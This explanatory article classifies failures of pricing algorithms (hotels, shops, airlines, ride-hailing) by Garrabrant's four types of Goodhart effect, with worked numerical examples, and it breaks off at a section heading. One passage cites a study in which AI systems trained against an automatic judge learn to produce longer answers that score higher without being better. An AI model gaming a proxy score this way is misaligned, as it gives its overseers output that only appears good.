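# Pricing Algorithm Failures Classified by Type of Goodhart Effect

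## What pricing algorithms optimise and four ways the measure can fail

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets or recommends prices from data. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) defines algorithmic pricing as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices", with managers choosing the rules, constraints and objectives and the program working out the prices. The objective must be something a computer can calculate, usually revenue or profit over a short period. The owners of the business generally also want lasting profits, returning customers and no legal trouble. A program can therefore do better on its objective and still leave the owners worse off.

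Economists and AI researchers relate this kind of failure to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people turn it into a target. One classification divides the mechanisms behind the law into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Applied to prices, this classification separates failures that may look alike in the accounts but have different causes and perhaps need different remedies.

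### How the software arrives at a price

The simplest pricing programs apply fixed rules. Airlines, for example, have long used rules of thumb such as raising fares by 20 per cent once a flight is a quarter full (Constantin, 2026, *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes*). More elaborate systems use a demand model, which estimates how many units will sell at each price. The program fits the model to past sales, multiplies each candidate price by its predicted sales, subtracts costs if the objective is profit, and picks the price with the highest result. Customers then buy or don't, and their choices become data for the next estimate. Other programs have no explicit demand model and learn by trying prices and keeping those that earn well. A language model can also set prices from written instructions.

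Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that buy pricing advice from a European revenue management company. The company's program uses all bookings, along with the weather, local events, public holidays, the hotel's reputation and competitors' prices. It recommends a price for each combination of room and arrival date, aiming to maximise the hotel's revenue. The hotel manager sees the recommendation beside the current price and can accept it with one click, enter a different price or keep the current one. Recommendations changed about once every seven days, but managers changed prices only about once every 35. When they did, they copied the recommendation exactly in about 85 per cent of cases.

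By late 2026 such software had spread well beyond travel. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, describe its use for flights, hotel rooms and rides, and more recently in ordinary shops, where electronic shelf labels let a store change a price without printing a new tag. They cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy Simon-Kucher of more than 2,200 business leaders, 28 per cent of whom said they used AI software for "real-time price optimization".

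Some automated prices change infrequently. Spann and colleagues surveyed 71 pricing managers, a small sample recruited through a professional platform and LinkedIn. About two-thirds worked for companies with pricing algorithms, and about half of those companies changed prices once a quarter or less often. Managers also restrict the prices that software can set. At a chain of gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums, they limited the price gap between comparable products, so that the program could not charge $10 for a plush raccoon and $90 for a plush penguin even if its calculations favoured doing so. This limit suggests that the managers cared about something their formula left out.

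### Nightly revenue and a business that lasts

Suppose a family-run hotel with 50 rooms, about the average size in the study by Garcia and colleagues, uses software that maximises nightly revenue. The software sets prices on behalf of the owner, who is called the principal. The owner wants the business to still be solvent in ten years. Nightly revenue is a proxy for that goal, meaning a measured quantity that the software maximises instead.

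Nightly revenue is a reasonable proxy for how well a hotel is doing. A hotel that earns little each night will not last, and on most nights a price that raises revenue is also good for the business. During a trade fair, though, the software may triple the rate and still fill every room, setting a revenue record for the week. Some regulars who used to come every month cannot afford a room, and a few of them switch to another hotel for good, which the nightly figures do not record as a loss.

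A second, less obvious gap arises because the software must choose tonight's price before it can observe tonight's revenue, so it directly maximises a forecast. The forecast is a proxy for actual revenue, which is itself a proxy for the lasting success of the business. Either proxy can fail. A program needs a definite formula to maximise, but Garcia and colleagues can leave the second relationship open in their economic analysis. They assume that an optimal price exists and stay agnostic about whether it maximises revenue, profit, reputation or some combination of these over time.

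### From Goodhart's law to four types

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to the law is in his paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, in a collection that grew out of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. Goodhart claimed that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

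In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that this one sentence covers at least four mechanisms. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of the scheme, illustrates all four with basketball, where height goes with ability:

- **Regressional:** the tallest person in a group is probably good at the game but probably not the best, because height is only part of ability.
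- **Extremal:** the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.
- **Causal:** someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller will be disappointed.
- **Adversarial:** a player who knows that scouts look for height may lie about it.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives each type a simple formal model, in which G is the goal and M is the measure used as its proxy. The decision-maker cannot observe G, and so accepts only states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse. The paper takes its examples from wind speeds, school tests and bounties on cobras. It does not discuss prices, so the hotel cases that follow apply its definitions but do not come from it.

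### Selection alone: regressional and extremal

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. In the model M = G + ε, where G is the true value and ε is a random error, an option with a very high M probably has both a high G and a positive error. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which an option's M exceeds the mean is error. A hotel that forecasts its earnings at forty candidate prices and picks the price with the highest forecast should therefore expect to earn less than that forecast, even if none of the forty forecasts is biased.

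Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly mild in their model because a high score still indicates a better option, but this depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews later results on this dependence. As very large errors become more common relative to very large values of the goal, stronger selection on the proxy first stops helping, and in the worst cases it lowers the expected value of the goal.

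Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into conditions unlike those in which the link between M and G was observed. It has two subtypes.

In *model insufficiency*, a single relationship may hold everywhere, but the decision-maker's model of it is too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant write M = G(s) + G′(s), where s is the state of the world and the second term can be read as the simplification's error, which is small in the familiar region and larger outside it. A hotel that has only charged between €100 and €150 might fit a straight line to its sales and conclude that €200 would earn the most, although real demand departs from that line well before €200.

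In a *change of regime*, the relationship between M and G changes at some boundary a, so that G = M + x when M is at most a and G = M + y when M is greater. The hotel would face such a boundary if its business guests' employers reimbursed no more than €180 a night. A model that fits every sale up to €180 could then be badly wrong at €181.

In these definitions, selection pushes a system into unfamiliar conditions. An outside event can do the same, as when surge pricing, the automatic fare increase on ride-hailing apps, operates during an emergency. Calling such a case extremal uses the word more loosely than Manheim and Garrabrant do.

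Neither type requires the decision-maker to alter how M and G are connected. Ranking options by an imperfect score is enough.

### Intervention: causal

Causal Goodhart covers the failures that arise because a firm setting a price also acts on the market it has been measuring. In Garrabrant's basic version, M and G move together in past data, but M does not cause G. Either G causes M or a third factor causes both, so raising M by other means does not change G.

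Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, points out that hotels tend to raise prices as they fill up, so a high posted price is a good predictor of high occupancy. A rival chain could use that pattern to estimate how full its competitors are, but the pattern does not mean that a hotel could fill its rooms by raising every price by 5 per cent. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* reports that researchers have documented the correlation widely in hotel data. Athey told Klotz in *The Perils of Applying AI Prediction to Complex Decisions* that more data of the same kind does not help, because a business needs to know what would have happened at a different price.

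The case fits the causal type because the failure appears only when someone acts, though Athey does not use Goodhart's vocabulary. The records show that the hotel was nearly full on nights when it charged €200, but it will be nearly empty if it charges €200 on a wet Tuesday in November.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three subtypes by the point at which the intervention lands.

- **Shared cause.** A factor X drives both M and G, and the decision-maker sets X to its maximum. X no longer varies, so only the error terms still connect M with G. Suppose that a prominent place on a booking website brings a hotel both bookings tonight and future regulars. If the software cuts prices to hold the top place every night, the remaining ups and downs in bookings reveal little about how many regulars the hotel is gaining.
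- **Intermediary.** G affects X, and X affects M. The decision-maker sets X directly, and M becomes independent of G. Satisfied guests book early, and early bookings raise this month's revenue. Once the software buys early bookings with deep discounts, revenue can rise whether or not anyone was satisfied.
- **Metric manipulation.** The decision-maker sets M itself and touches nothing else. A hotel that charges guests today for next month's stays improves this week's revenue and earns no more over the year.

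This can happen even to well-informed people. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses accurate wind measurements to choose a site for windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind.

Not every pricing failure is causal, even though setting a price is always an intervention. A useful check is whether the failure could still happen with a correct estimate of the effect of price. If it could, it belongs to another type. A hotel could vary its prices at random between €100 and €150 and learn the effect within that range without any causal mistake. It could still pick a price whose forecast was too favourable by chance, which is a regressional failure, or misjudge demand at €200, which is an extremal one.

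### Another agent: adversarial

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goal, which Garrabrant calls W. That party knows the principal is selecting for high M, and arranges for high M to coincide with high W instead of high G. If a hotel's software emails a discount to everyone who abandons a booking, some guests will learn to abandon bookings to get the discount.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who exploit the measure for their own ends from agents whom the principal rewards for raising it. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes. A hotel owner who pays the manager a bonus on nightly revenue risks a cobra effect. Either kind of agent may use any of the earlier mechanisms, by exploiting noise, pushing the system to extremes or intervening in its causes.

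*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) presents a model of this type, in which a statistician fits a prediction formula to honest data and makes it public. People then alter their own data to obtain a higher prediction. If a characteristic has weight β in the formula and shifting it by an amount a costs ca²/2, each person will shift it by β/c. This inflates the prediction by β²/c, so doubling the weight quadruples the distortion. Checking the formula against the original data would not expose the problem, because people had no reason to alter their data when the statistician collected it.

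The four types often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, and a single failure may fit more than one. One example is Zillow Offers, a scheme in which a property website bought houses at prices informed by an algorithm.

### Whose goal, and which mistakes count

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect relative to the optimiser's intended goal, so the same price can be a failure for one party and a success for another. Constantin reports that AI pricing is removing bargain fares from busy air routes, because airlines now sell fewer seats for less than they think travellers will pay. Travellers have reason to complain, but the airlines' proxy and goal are still moving together, so there is no Goodhart effect. Durbin and D'Innocenzio note that the US Federal Trade Commission challenged Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing tool, in an anti-monopoly lawsuit in 2023. Likewise,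 if the tool raised Amazon's profits as intended, any harm to shoppers is a matter for competition law rather than a Goodhart effect.

Whether a measure is a poor proxy can depend on how fully the seller's goals are described. California prosecutors sued the retailer Target in 2022, alleging that its app showed lower prices before shoppers entered a store and raised them once they were inside. Target said the app provided accurate prices, which can differ between stores and channels. It agreed to pay $5 million and accept a ban on using location technology to raise prices. If the prosecutors were right, and if Target also wanted to obey the law and keep its customers' trust, then revenue per visit was a poor proxy for Target's own goals.

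A seller and the company that supplies its pricing software may also have different interests. In the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, the software company advertises its clients' revenue gains and would like prices to change often, but each change takes the manager's time and attention. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommended price changes are about a fifth larger than the program's private information warrants, which prompts managers to act sooner. The recommendation works as the software company intends, but a manager who reads it as a measure of the best price is relying on a number that the company has distorted. This resembles adversarial Goodhart, although Garcia and colleagues do not call it that.

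The classification excludes plain errors because it covers only failures that optimisation causes. A hotel employee who types €12.00 instead of €120.00 costs the hotel money, but the same slip would do as much damage on a printed price list, with no optimisation involved. The distinction is less clear when a search finds the error. Suppose a retailer has ten thousand products and someone enters the cost of one as 40 cents instead of €40. A person checking a few products at random would almost certainly miss the mistake, but a program that ranks all ten thousand by predicted profit margin may put that product first and promote it heavily. The typing mistake is still an ordinary error, but ranking the product first because the mistake inflated its predicted margin is regressional Goodhart.

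## Theory: how each failure arises in a pricing model

This section uses a few invented numbers to show how each of the four types of Goodhart effect arises in a pricing model, then uses published research to show what happens at a more realistic scale.

### Regressional: the luckiest of 20 prices

A shop estimates the weekly profit from a product at 20 candidate prices. The true profits average 100, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5. Each estimate is the true profit plus a random error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. True profits and errors are independent and follow normal distributions. The shop sees only the estimates and picks the price with the highest estimated profit.

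True profits and errors are independent, so their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. The estimates therefore have a variance of 25 + 100 = 125 and a standard deviation of about 11.2. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning price's estimated profit is on average about 21 above the mean.

Only part of that lead is real. The best prediction of the true profit G from the estimate M is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. The error is independent of G, so this covariance is simply the variance of G, and the slope is

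25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2.

The winner is therefore only about 4 better than average (0.2 × 21), and the other 17 is luck. Multiplying the apparent lead by 0.2, a correction statisticians call shrinkage, lowers the forecast from 121 to 104.

The shop still does better than if it had picked a price at random, but it would gain 9 if it could see the true profits. Four times as much data at each price would halve the errors and raise the factor to 0.5, so the winning price would look 13 better and be about 7 better. With the original errors, trying 200 prices instead of 20 would produce a winner that looks 31 better and is 6 better. The wider search earns a little more profit than the original one, but the shop overestimates that profit by much more.

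James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The entry *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives their simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some of their published figures after finding a mistake in a simulation, but they still found that disappointment generally shrinks as the true values move further apart. The same is true of the shop. If its true profits had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, the part of the winner's lead that is due to luck would fall from 17 to about 8.

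Shrinkage corrects the forecast but often doesn't change the decision. The shop's estimates are all equally noisy, so the price with the highest estimate is still its best choice. If some estimates were noisier than others, shrinkage could change the ranking. For example, an estimate of 121 with an error of 10 shrinks to 104, while an estimate of 112 with an error of 5 shrinks to 106, so the second price becomes the better choice.

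Errors in a demand model can also cost more in one direction than in the other. In *Post-estimation Adjustments in Data-driven Decision-making with Applications in Pricing*, Albert, Biggs and colleagues (2025) study a seller whose sales are a − θp, where p is the price and θ measures how strongly buyers react to it. Suppose a hotel sells 100 − 0.5p rooms. Its best price is €100, which fills 50 rooms and earns €5,000. If the hotel estimates θ at 0.25, it charges €200 and sells nothing. If it estimates 0.75, an error of the same size, it charges about €67 and still earns €4,444. Albert and colleagues therefore adjust the estimate of θ upwards, which lowers the price. Common shrinkage methods pull the estimate towards zero, which would raise the price and make the more expensive error more likely.

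Any shrinkage also needs an assumption about how widely the true values vary. If the shop had assumed that its true profits had a standard deviation of 10, it would have used a factor of 0.5 and expected a gain of 10 instead of 4. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address this problem at Meta, which uses online experiments both to choose the best version of a product and to report how good it is. Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor to make the results less sensitive to the starting assumption. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on whether the firm mainly wants an accurate value for the winner or a choice it will not regret.

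### Fifty beers and a 361 per cent gain

Real price optimisation involves far more than 20 options. *Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization* (Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki, 2018) proves that the optimism does not depend on normal distributions. If every forecast is right on average, the forecast for the truly best price equals, on average, the best available profit. The program picks the price with the highest forecast, which is at least as high as that one. So the forecast for the chosen price is, on average, at least as high as the best available profit, which is the most the chosen price can truly earn.

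The simplest example is a bet on a fair coin. A gambler watches three tosses, bets on whichever side came up more often, and uses that side's frequency as the forecast chance of winning. Averaged over all possible results, the gambler expects to win 75 per cent of the time but wins only 50 per cent.

Ito and colleagues then simulated a shop with between 10 and 60 products, each with five possible prices. Ten products already allow almost ten million price combinations. With 500 training observations, the gap between forecast and true revenue widened rapidly as they added products.

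They also fitted a demand model to 35 months of real sales records for 50 beers at a medium-sized supermarket in Tokyo, then computed the best prices for the following day. The store's actual gross profit in the past data was 106,348 yen. The model forecast 490,502 yen at the new prices, 361 per cent higher, which they dismissed as unrealistic. After correction, the forecast was 124,477 yen, 17 per cent higher than the actual profit.

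Their correction refits the demand model to smaller random samples, which makes the model's errors larger, and optimises the prices again each time. It then measures how quickly the forecast profit rises with the size of the errors. This rate equals the bias in the original forecast, so the correction subtracts it. A simpler method chooses prices using one part of the data and evaluates them using the rest. This removes the upward bias but tends to underestimate the profit, because the program has less data for choosing prices.

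The 17 per cent figure is more plausible than the 361 per cent, but sales data can't confirm it because nobody charged the new prices. The correction also assumes that the demand model's estimates are right on average, which may not be true for 50 beers whose prices affect each other's sales.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how much research depends on that assumption. They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to improve a decision and report the gain. Of the 55 they found, 53 used a model to calculate the gain, and 35 used the same model they had used to choose the decision. Revenue management, which includes pricing, accounted for 24 of the 53. The most common defence of these calculations was that the model predicted accurately. Others were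 that its results were stable or that the researchers had split their data.

None of these defences is sufficient. In one of the paper's examples, the result of a decision rises in a straight line as the decision variable goes from 0 to some point near 1, then drops to zero at 1. If that point is 0.99 and the peak is 100, an analyst might fit a straight line through the origin to unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over the whole range. The line's typical error is less than 6 on a scale of 100, and that error would be the same on any split of the data. But the line forecasts 99.5 at a value of 1, where the true result is zero, and the program chooses 1 because the line is highest there.

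Bastani and colleagues call this a winner's curse, their term for the optimizer's curse, but it has little to do with luck. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme it is closer to the model-insufficiency form of extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the decision to a region where a simplified model is most wrong. Unlike in the usual extremal case, the data already cover this region, but it is so small that errors there barely affect the model's average accuracy.

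More flexible models can also produce false gains. To stop them from fitting noise, analysts pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce, which can make a bad option that rarely appears in the records look better than it is. This adjustment is similar to the remedy for the 20 prices, but here it creates a new error. Bastani and colleagues tested a published method for matching refugees to cities on simulated data in which no assignment could beat a random one. The method estimated an increase in employment of about 60 per cent, within the range of 22 to 75 per cent reported in studies of real refugees. The real programmes may still work. After private correspondence about the critique, one of the research teams produced new estimates that do not rely on a model.

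Such estimates use past cases in which the decision was random. They count only the cases where that decision matches the new policy's choice, and weight them to represent everyone. When there are many possible prices, few cases match, so the results can be very noisy. The shop with 20 prices does not need this method if it tests each price on comparable customers, because the ordinary average for each price is then unbiased and the standard corrections work. The difficulty arises when a model sets a different price for each customer or product.

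### Extremal: a demand line beyond its data

A seller has charged prices between 8 and 12, and sales at each price p were exactly 200 − 5p. The software extends this line to all prices and finds that revenue, p(200 − 5p), is highest at a price of 20. It forecasts sales of 100 units and revenue of 2,000 at that price.

Above a price of 15, however, each one-unit increase loses 25 buyers instead of 5, perhaps because a competitor charges 15. Sales fall from 125 at a price of 15 to zero at 20.

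| Price | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| 15 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| 16 | 1,920 | 1,600 |
| 18 | 1,980 | 900 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0 |

The best price is 15, so the software should have raised the price above 12 but stopped at 15. The further increase to 20 had a forecast gain of less than 7 per cent but eliminated all of the revenue.

Extra data from prices between 8 and 12 would never reveal the mistake, because the line fits those data perfectly. More data would have helped the shop with 20 candidate prices, whose only problem was noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes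 sharply.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a change of regime, with the boundary at 15. A richer model would not have found the boundary, because the records contained no sign of it. If demand had bent gradually, with a slight curve visible between 8 and 12, the failure would have been model insufficiency, and a more careful analyst might have caught it.

### When more optimisation is useless and when it is harmful

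The 20 prices and the bent demand line respond differently to more optimization. A wider search among noisy prices still finds slightly better ones, but following the wrong line further loses everything. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that random error alone can produce either pattern, or one in between. The paper takes the familiar model, in which the measure M is the goal G plus an independent error, and raises the threshold that M must exceed. The effect on G depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how common very large errors are.

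If a good option is worth 1 and a poor one is worth 0, the good option needs an error of at least 9 to reach a threshold of 10, and the poor one needs an error of at least 10.

- With normal errors, very large errors are so rare that the good option's relative advantage grows as the bar rises. Stricter selection keeps improving G.
- With exponential errors, whose frequency falls by a constant proportion for each extra unit of size, the advantage is the same at every high bar. Raising the bar further eliminates good and poor options at the same rate, so it is useless.
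- With power-law errors, whose frequency falls much more slowly, the advantage disappears. If the decay power is 3.5, the good option is 5.7 times as likely as the poor one to clear a bar of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to clear a bar of 10 and 1.03 times as likely to clear a bar of 100.

In the power-law case, the average value of the selected options rises and then falls back to what a random choice would have given. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the useless case a weak Goodhart's law and the harmful case a strong one. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the measure's errors have the heavier tail. If the errors have the thinner tail, the measure becomes more reliable under strict selection.

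They also offer a rough guide to how strictly one can select on a measure when errors have heavy tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14 per cent. A program that picks one price out of a hundred is selecting the top 1 per cent, which would require a correlation of 0.99995 to be safe. The guide is probably too strict for many markets, since in some of their own cases the harm begins only at much stricter selection, and with normal errors it does not occur at all.

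Demand models can produce heavy-tailed errors when they divide by an estimated parameter. In the model that Albert and colleagues study, the best price is a/2θ and the revenue forecast at that price is a²/4θ. For the hotel that sells 100 − 0.5p rooms, the correct forecast is €5,000. If a small sample gives an estimate of 0.05 for θ instead of 0.5, the software recommends €1,000 a night and forecasts €50,000. As the estimate approaches zero, the forecast grows without limit. A chain that ranked thousands of rooms or products by forecast revenue would tend to put these cases at the top. Setting a minimum value for θ would prevent the worst of them.

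Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. When both are normal and the bar is high, the expected value of the goal is roughly the bar multiplied by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With the shop's figures of 25, 100 and 0, the expression equals 0.2, the shrinkage factor from before. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that selection keeps improving the goal if true values vary more than errors do. They call this outcome benign, because it happens even though the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero.

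Because the errors in the shop vary more than the true profits, dependence between the two could reverse the result. If c were −30, meaning that forecasts overstated profit the most where true profits were lowest, the factor would be about −0.08, and a higher estimate would indicate a slightly worse price. The bent demand line is an extreme case of this pattern, since above 15 the forecast is most inflated where actual revenue is lowest.

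Dependence between the error and the goal can be even worse when the errors are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal declines faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a light tail does not guarantee safety once the errors depend on the goal.

### Causal: charging the busy-night price on a quiet night

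A hotel with 100 rooms charges €200 on busy nights and sells 90 rooms. On quiet nights it charges €100 and sells 50. Software that treats price as the cause of this difference in sales estimates that raising the price by €100 sells 40 more rooms. It charges €200 on a quiet night and forecasts revenue of €18,000. The hotel sells 20 rooms and earns €4,000, which is €1,000 less than on a usual quiet night.

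Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction between selection and intervention helps to classify this failure. Someone can still use the correlation to identify busy nights from their rates, but the software sets the rates itself. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Garrabrant uses this distinction to test for causal Goodhart, which, unlike the other three types, disappears if one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of creating them.

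The software doesn't account for a shared cause, the number of travellers in town, which drives both the price and the sales. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mistake "ignored shared cause". When the decision-maker only selects, they don't class it as causal Goodhart, but say it makes regressional or extremal effects worse. The hotel's failure is causal because the software acts on the mistake by changing the price, which leaves the number of travellers as it was. This is what they call metric manipulation, except that in their model manipulating the measure doesn't affect the goal, whereas a higher room rate drives guests away.

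The causal label seems better than the extremal one here because the error comes from how the hotel chose its past prices. Charging €200 on a few randomly chosen quiet nights would reveal the error, while ten more years under the old pricing policy would not. One could still call the case extremal, because the records contain no quiet night at €200. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that an ignored shared cause resembles extremal Goodhart once its value is fixed, as it is when the software's analysis is limited to quiet nights.

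Researchers draw the line between regressional and causal Goodhart in different places. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against an imperfect automatic judge, treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. If good answers tend to be long, a judge may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better. This example would not be causal under Garrabrant's test, because nobody intervenes on a price.

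### What sales records can and cannot settle

The hotel could avoid its mistake by recording which nights were busy. Sellers often lack such information, and without it even unlimited records may not reveal the best price. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) demonstrates this with a campus shop that buys hooded sweatshirts for $19 and has sold them at either $20 or $28. Average daily sales were 10/9 at $20 and 1/9 at $28. Alice, an analyst, multiplies these by the margins of $1 and $9, gets daily profits of $1.11 and $1.00, and recommends $20. Her colleague Bob has another demand model that fits the same records exactly. It predicts daily profits of $1.07 and $1.36, so he recommends $28.

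Whether Alice or Bob is right depends on how the shop chose its prices, which the records don't show. If it chose them at random, Alice is right. Bob is right if the shop usually cut the price on days with a big home game, when more people wanted a sweatshirt. In that case the shop sold to its keenest customers mostly at $20, so the records understate how many people would pay $28. This is called confounding, because a third factor, the game, affected both price and sales.

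In a simulation by Bertsimas and Kallus, a hidden factor affected both past prices and past demand, so buyers look less sensitive to price in the records than they are. Even with unlimited records, an analyst would choose a price of 4.33 and forecast a profit of about 64, but the actual profit at that price is zero. The best price is 2.5, which earns 31.25.

Confounding does not always matter this much, because a seller needs a good price more than an accurate demand model. Bertsimas and Kallus prove that if true demand falls in a straight line and the confounding error is at most a fraction γ of the largest possible demand, the chosen price earns at least

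1 − 4γ − 4γ^(3/2) − γ²

of the best possible profit. An error of 10 per cent guarantees 46 per cent of that profit, and above about 17 per cent the formula guarantees nothing. The guarantee is stronger when sellers cut prices at times of high demand, as shops do when they combine discounts with advertising. Hotels do the opposite and raise prices when demand is high, so they don't get the stronger guarantee.

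Bertsimas and Kallus examined records of online car loans, treating the interest rate as the price. They divided the applicants into 16 groups by credit score, length of loan and date. A simple model that predicted acceptance from the rate alone produced rates that were detectably worse than the best in 9 groups. A more flexible model did so in 13, which suggests that the simple model's shape was not the main problem. A method that also accounted for how the lender had set each rate did so in only 2, and it recovered between 36 and 70 per cent of the profit that the prediction-only methods had lost. These comparisons assume that the records include everything relevant that influenced the lender, so randomised experiments are still needed to measure how sensitive buyers really are to price.

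### The spiral-down effect

Confounded records are a one-time problem if a firm sets a price only once, but most pricing software keeps learning from the sales its own decisions produce, which can make a modest error grow. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses such a loop at airlines. An airline sells the same seats at a full fare and a discount fare, and must decide how many to protect for passengers who will pay in full. It bases this number on past full-fare sales, overlooking that some passengers pay the full fare only when the discount has sold out.

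Littlewood's rule is the standard method for deciding how many seats to protect for full-fare customers. The airline protects seats until the chance of selling one more at the full fare falls to the ratio of the discount fare to the full fare. If full-fare demand is certain, the airline protects as many seats as it expects to sell at the full fare.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, with fares of $300 and $100. A group of 100 leisure travellers tries to book first, in random order. Half will pay no more than $100, and the other half prefer the $100 fare but will pay $300 if they must. Then 20 business travellers book at whatever fare is available, which by then is $300.

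In round one, the airline protects 80 seats for full-fare passengers and sells 20 at a discount to the first leisure travellers. The other 80 leisure travellers come too late for the discount, but 40 of them pay full fare, as do the 20 business travellers. The airline has sold 60 full-fare seats and earns $20,000.

In **round two**, the airline concludes that full-fare demand is 60 and protects 60 seats. Now 40 leisure travellers get the discount, including 20 who would have paid in full. Full-fare sales fall to 50 and revenue to $19,000.

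In round three, the airline protects 50 seats, sells 45 of them at the full fare and earns $18,500. It will protect 45 seats on the next flight.

The process settles at 40 protected seats and revenue of $18,000, although the airline could have earned $21,000 by offering no discounts. An airline that judged its software by forecast accuracy or full planes would not notice the loss, because both of these usual measures improve along the way. The number of empty seats falls from 20 to 10, then to 5 and finally to none. The forecast of full-fare sales is 20 too high on the first flight but ends up exactly right.

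Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, give a more severe example with random demand. The plane again has 100 seats, and the discount fare is 70 per cent of the full fare. The best policy is to protect 95 seats. An airline with a slightly wrong demand model protects 70 seats if it never updates the model. If it updates the model after each flight, the protection level falls over hundreds of flights to its worst possible value.

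Causal Goodhart is the closest match for spiral-down, although the spiral-down papers do not mention Goodhart's law. Full-fare sales are a reasonable measure of full-fare demand as long as the supply of discounts stays the same. When the airline changes that supply, it breaks the link between sales and demand. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly argue that tests on a fixed set of past data cannot reveal such problems in algorithms generally, because an algorithm in use changes the data it receives.

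### Adversarial: drivers who log off together

On a ride-hailing app, 50 drivers serve 50 riders at a fare of 20 each, so fares total 1,000. Then 20 drivers agree to log off. The app now has 30 drivers for 50 requests and doubles the fare to 40. The remaining drivers complete 30 rides for a total of 1,200, more than all 50 drivers earned before.

This result requires at least 30 of the original 50 riders to be willing to pay the doubled fare of 40. If only 25 would pay, the total would be 1,000 again and the drivers would gain nothing. With fewer than 25, they would earn less than before. The example also assumes that riders cannot easily wait a few minutes, walk or open a competitor's app, which is more plausible at an airport late at night than in a city centre at noon.

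It also requires the drivers to trust each other. The 30 who stay online earn 40 each, and the 20 who log off earn nothing. If they shared the money equally, everyone would get 24 instead of 20. But a driver who has logged off could do better by coming back early and taking a ride at 40, and if enough drivers did so, the shortage would end and the fare would drop. Drivers therefore have a reason to try this, but finding out how often they succeed would require observing real markets.

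The app measures scarcity by the ratio of requests to available drivers, and it raises fares to bring drivers to where riders need them. When drivers log off, they raise this ratio without changing how many drivers are in the area. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call this a cobra effect. In their model, a reward leads agents to look for a factor the designer had treated as fixed and change it to raise the measure. Here the factor is the drivers' willingness to stay online. The mechanism is again metric manipulation, but by the drivers instead of the app.

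The company might not notice the failure from its revenue. If it takes a quarter of each fare, its income rises from 250 to 300 while 20 people fail to get a ride, and the failure hurts the company only later, if those people stop using the app. An app that perfectly estimated how riders respond to each fare would still double the fare, because the error is in its model of the drivers.

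## Randomised price experiments: what sales records and short tests miss

Setting prices at random removes confounding, because random prices are unrelated to the season or the weather. When a large grocery chain tried it, shoppers were far less sensitive to price than the chain's ordinary sales records suggested. But random tests usually last a few weeks and cover part of a shop, while the owner cares about the whole business over many years.

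### 389,890 random prices

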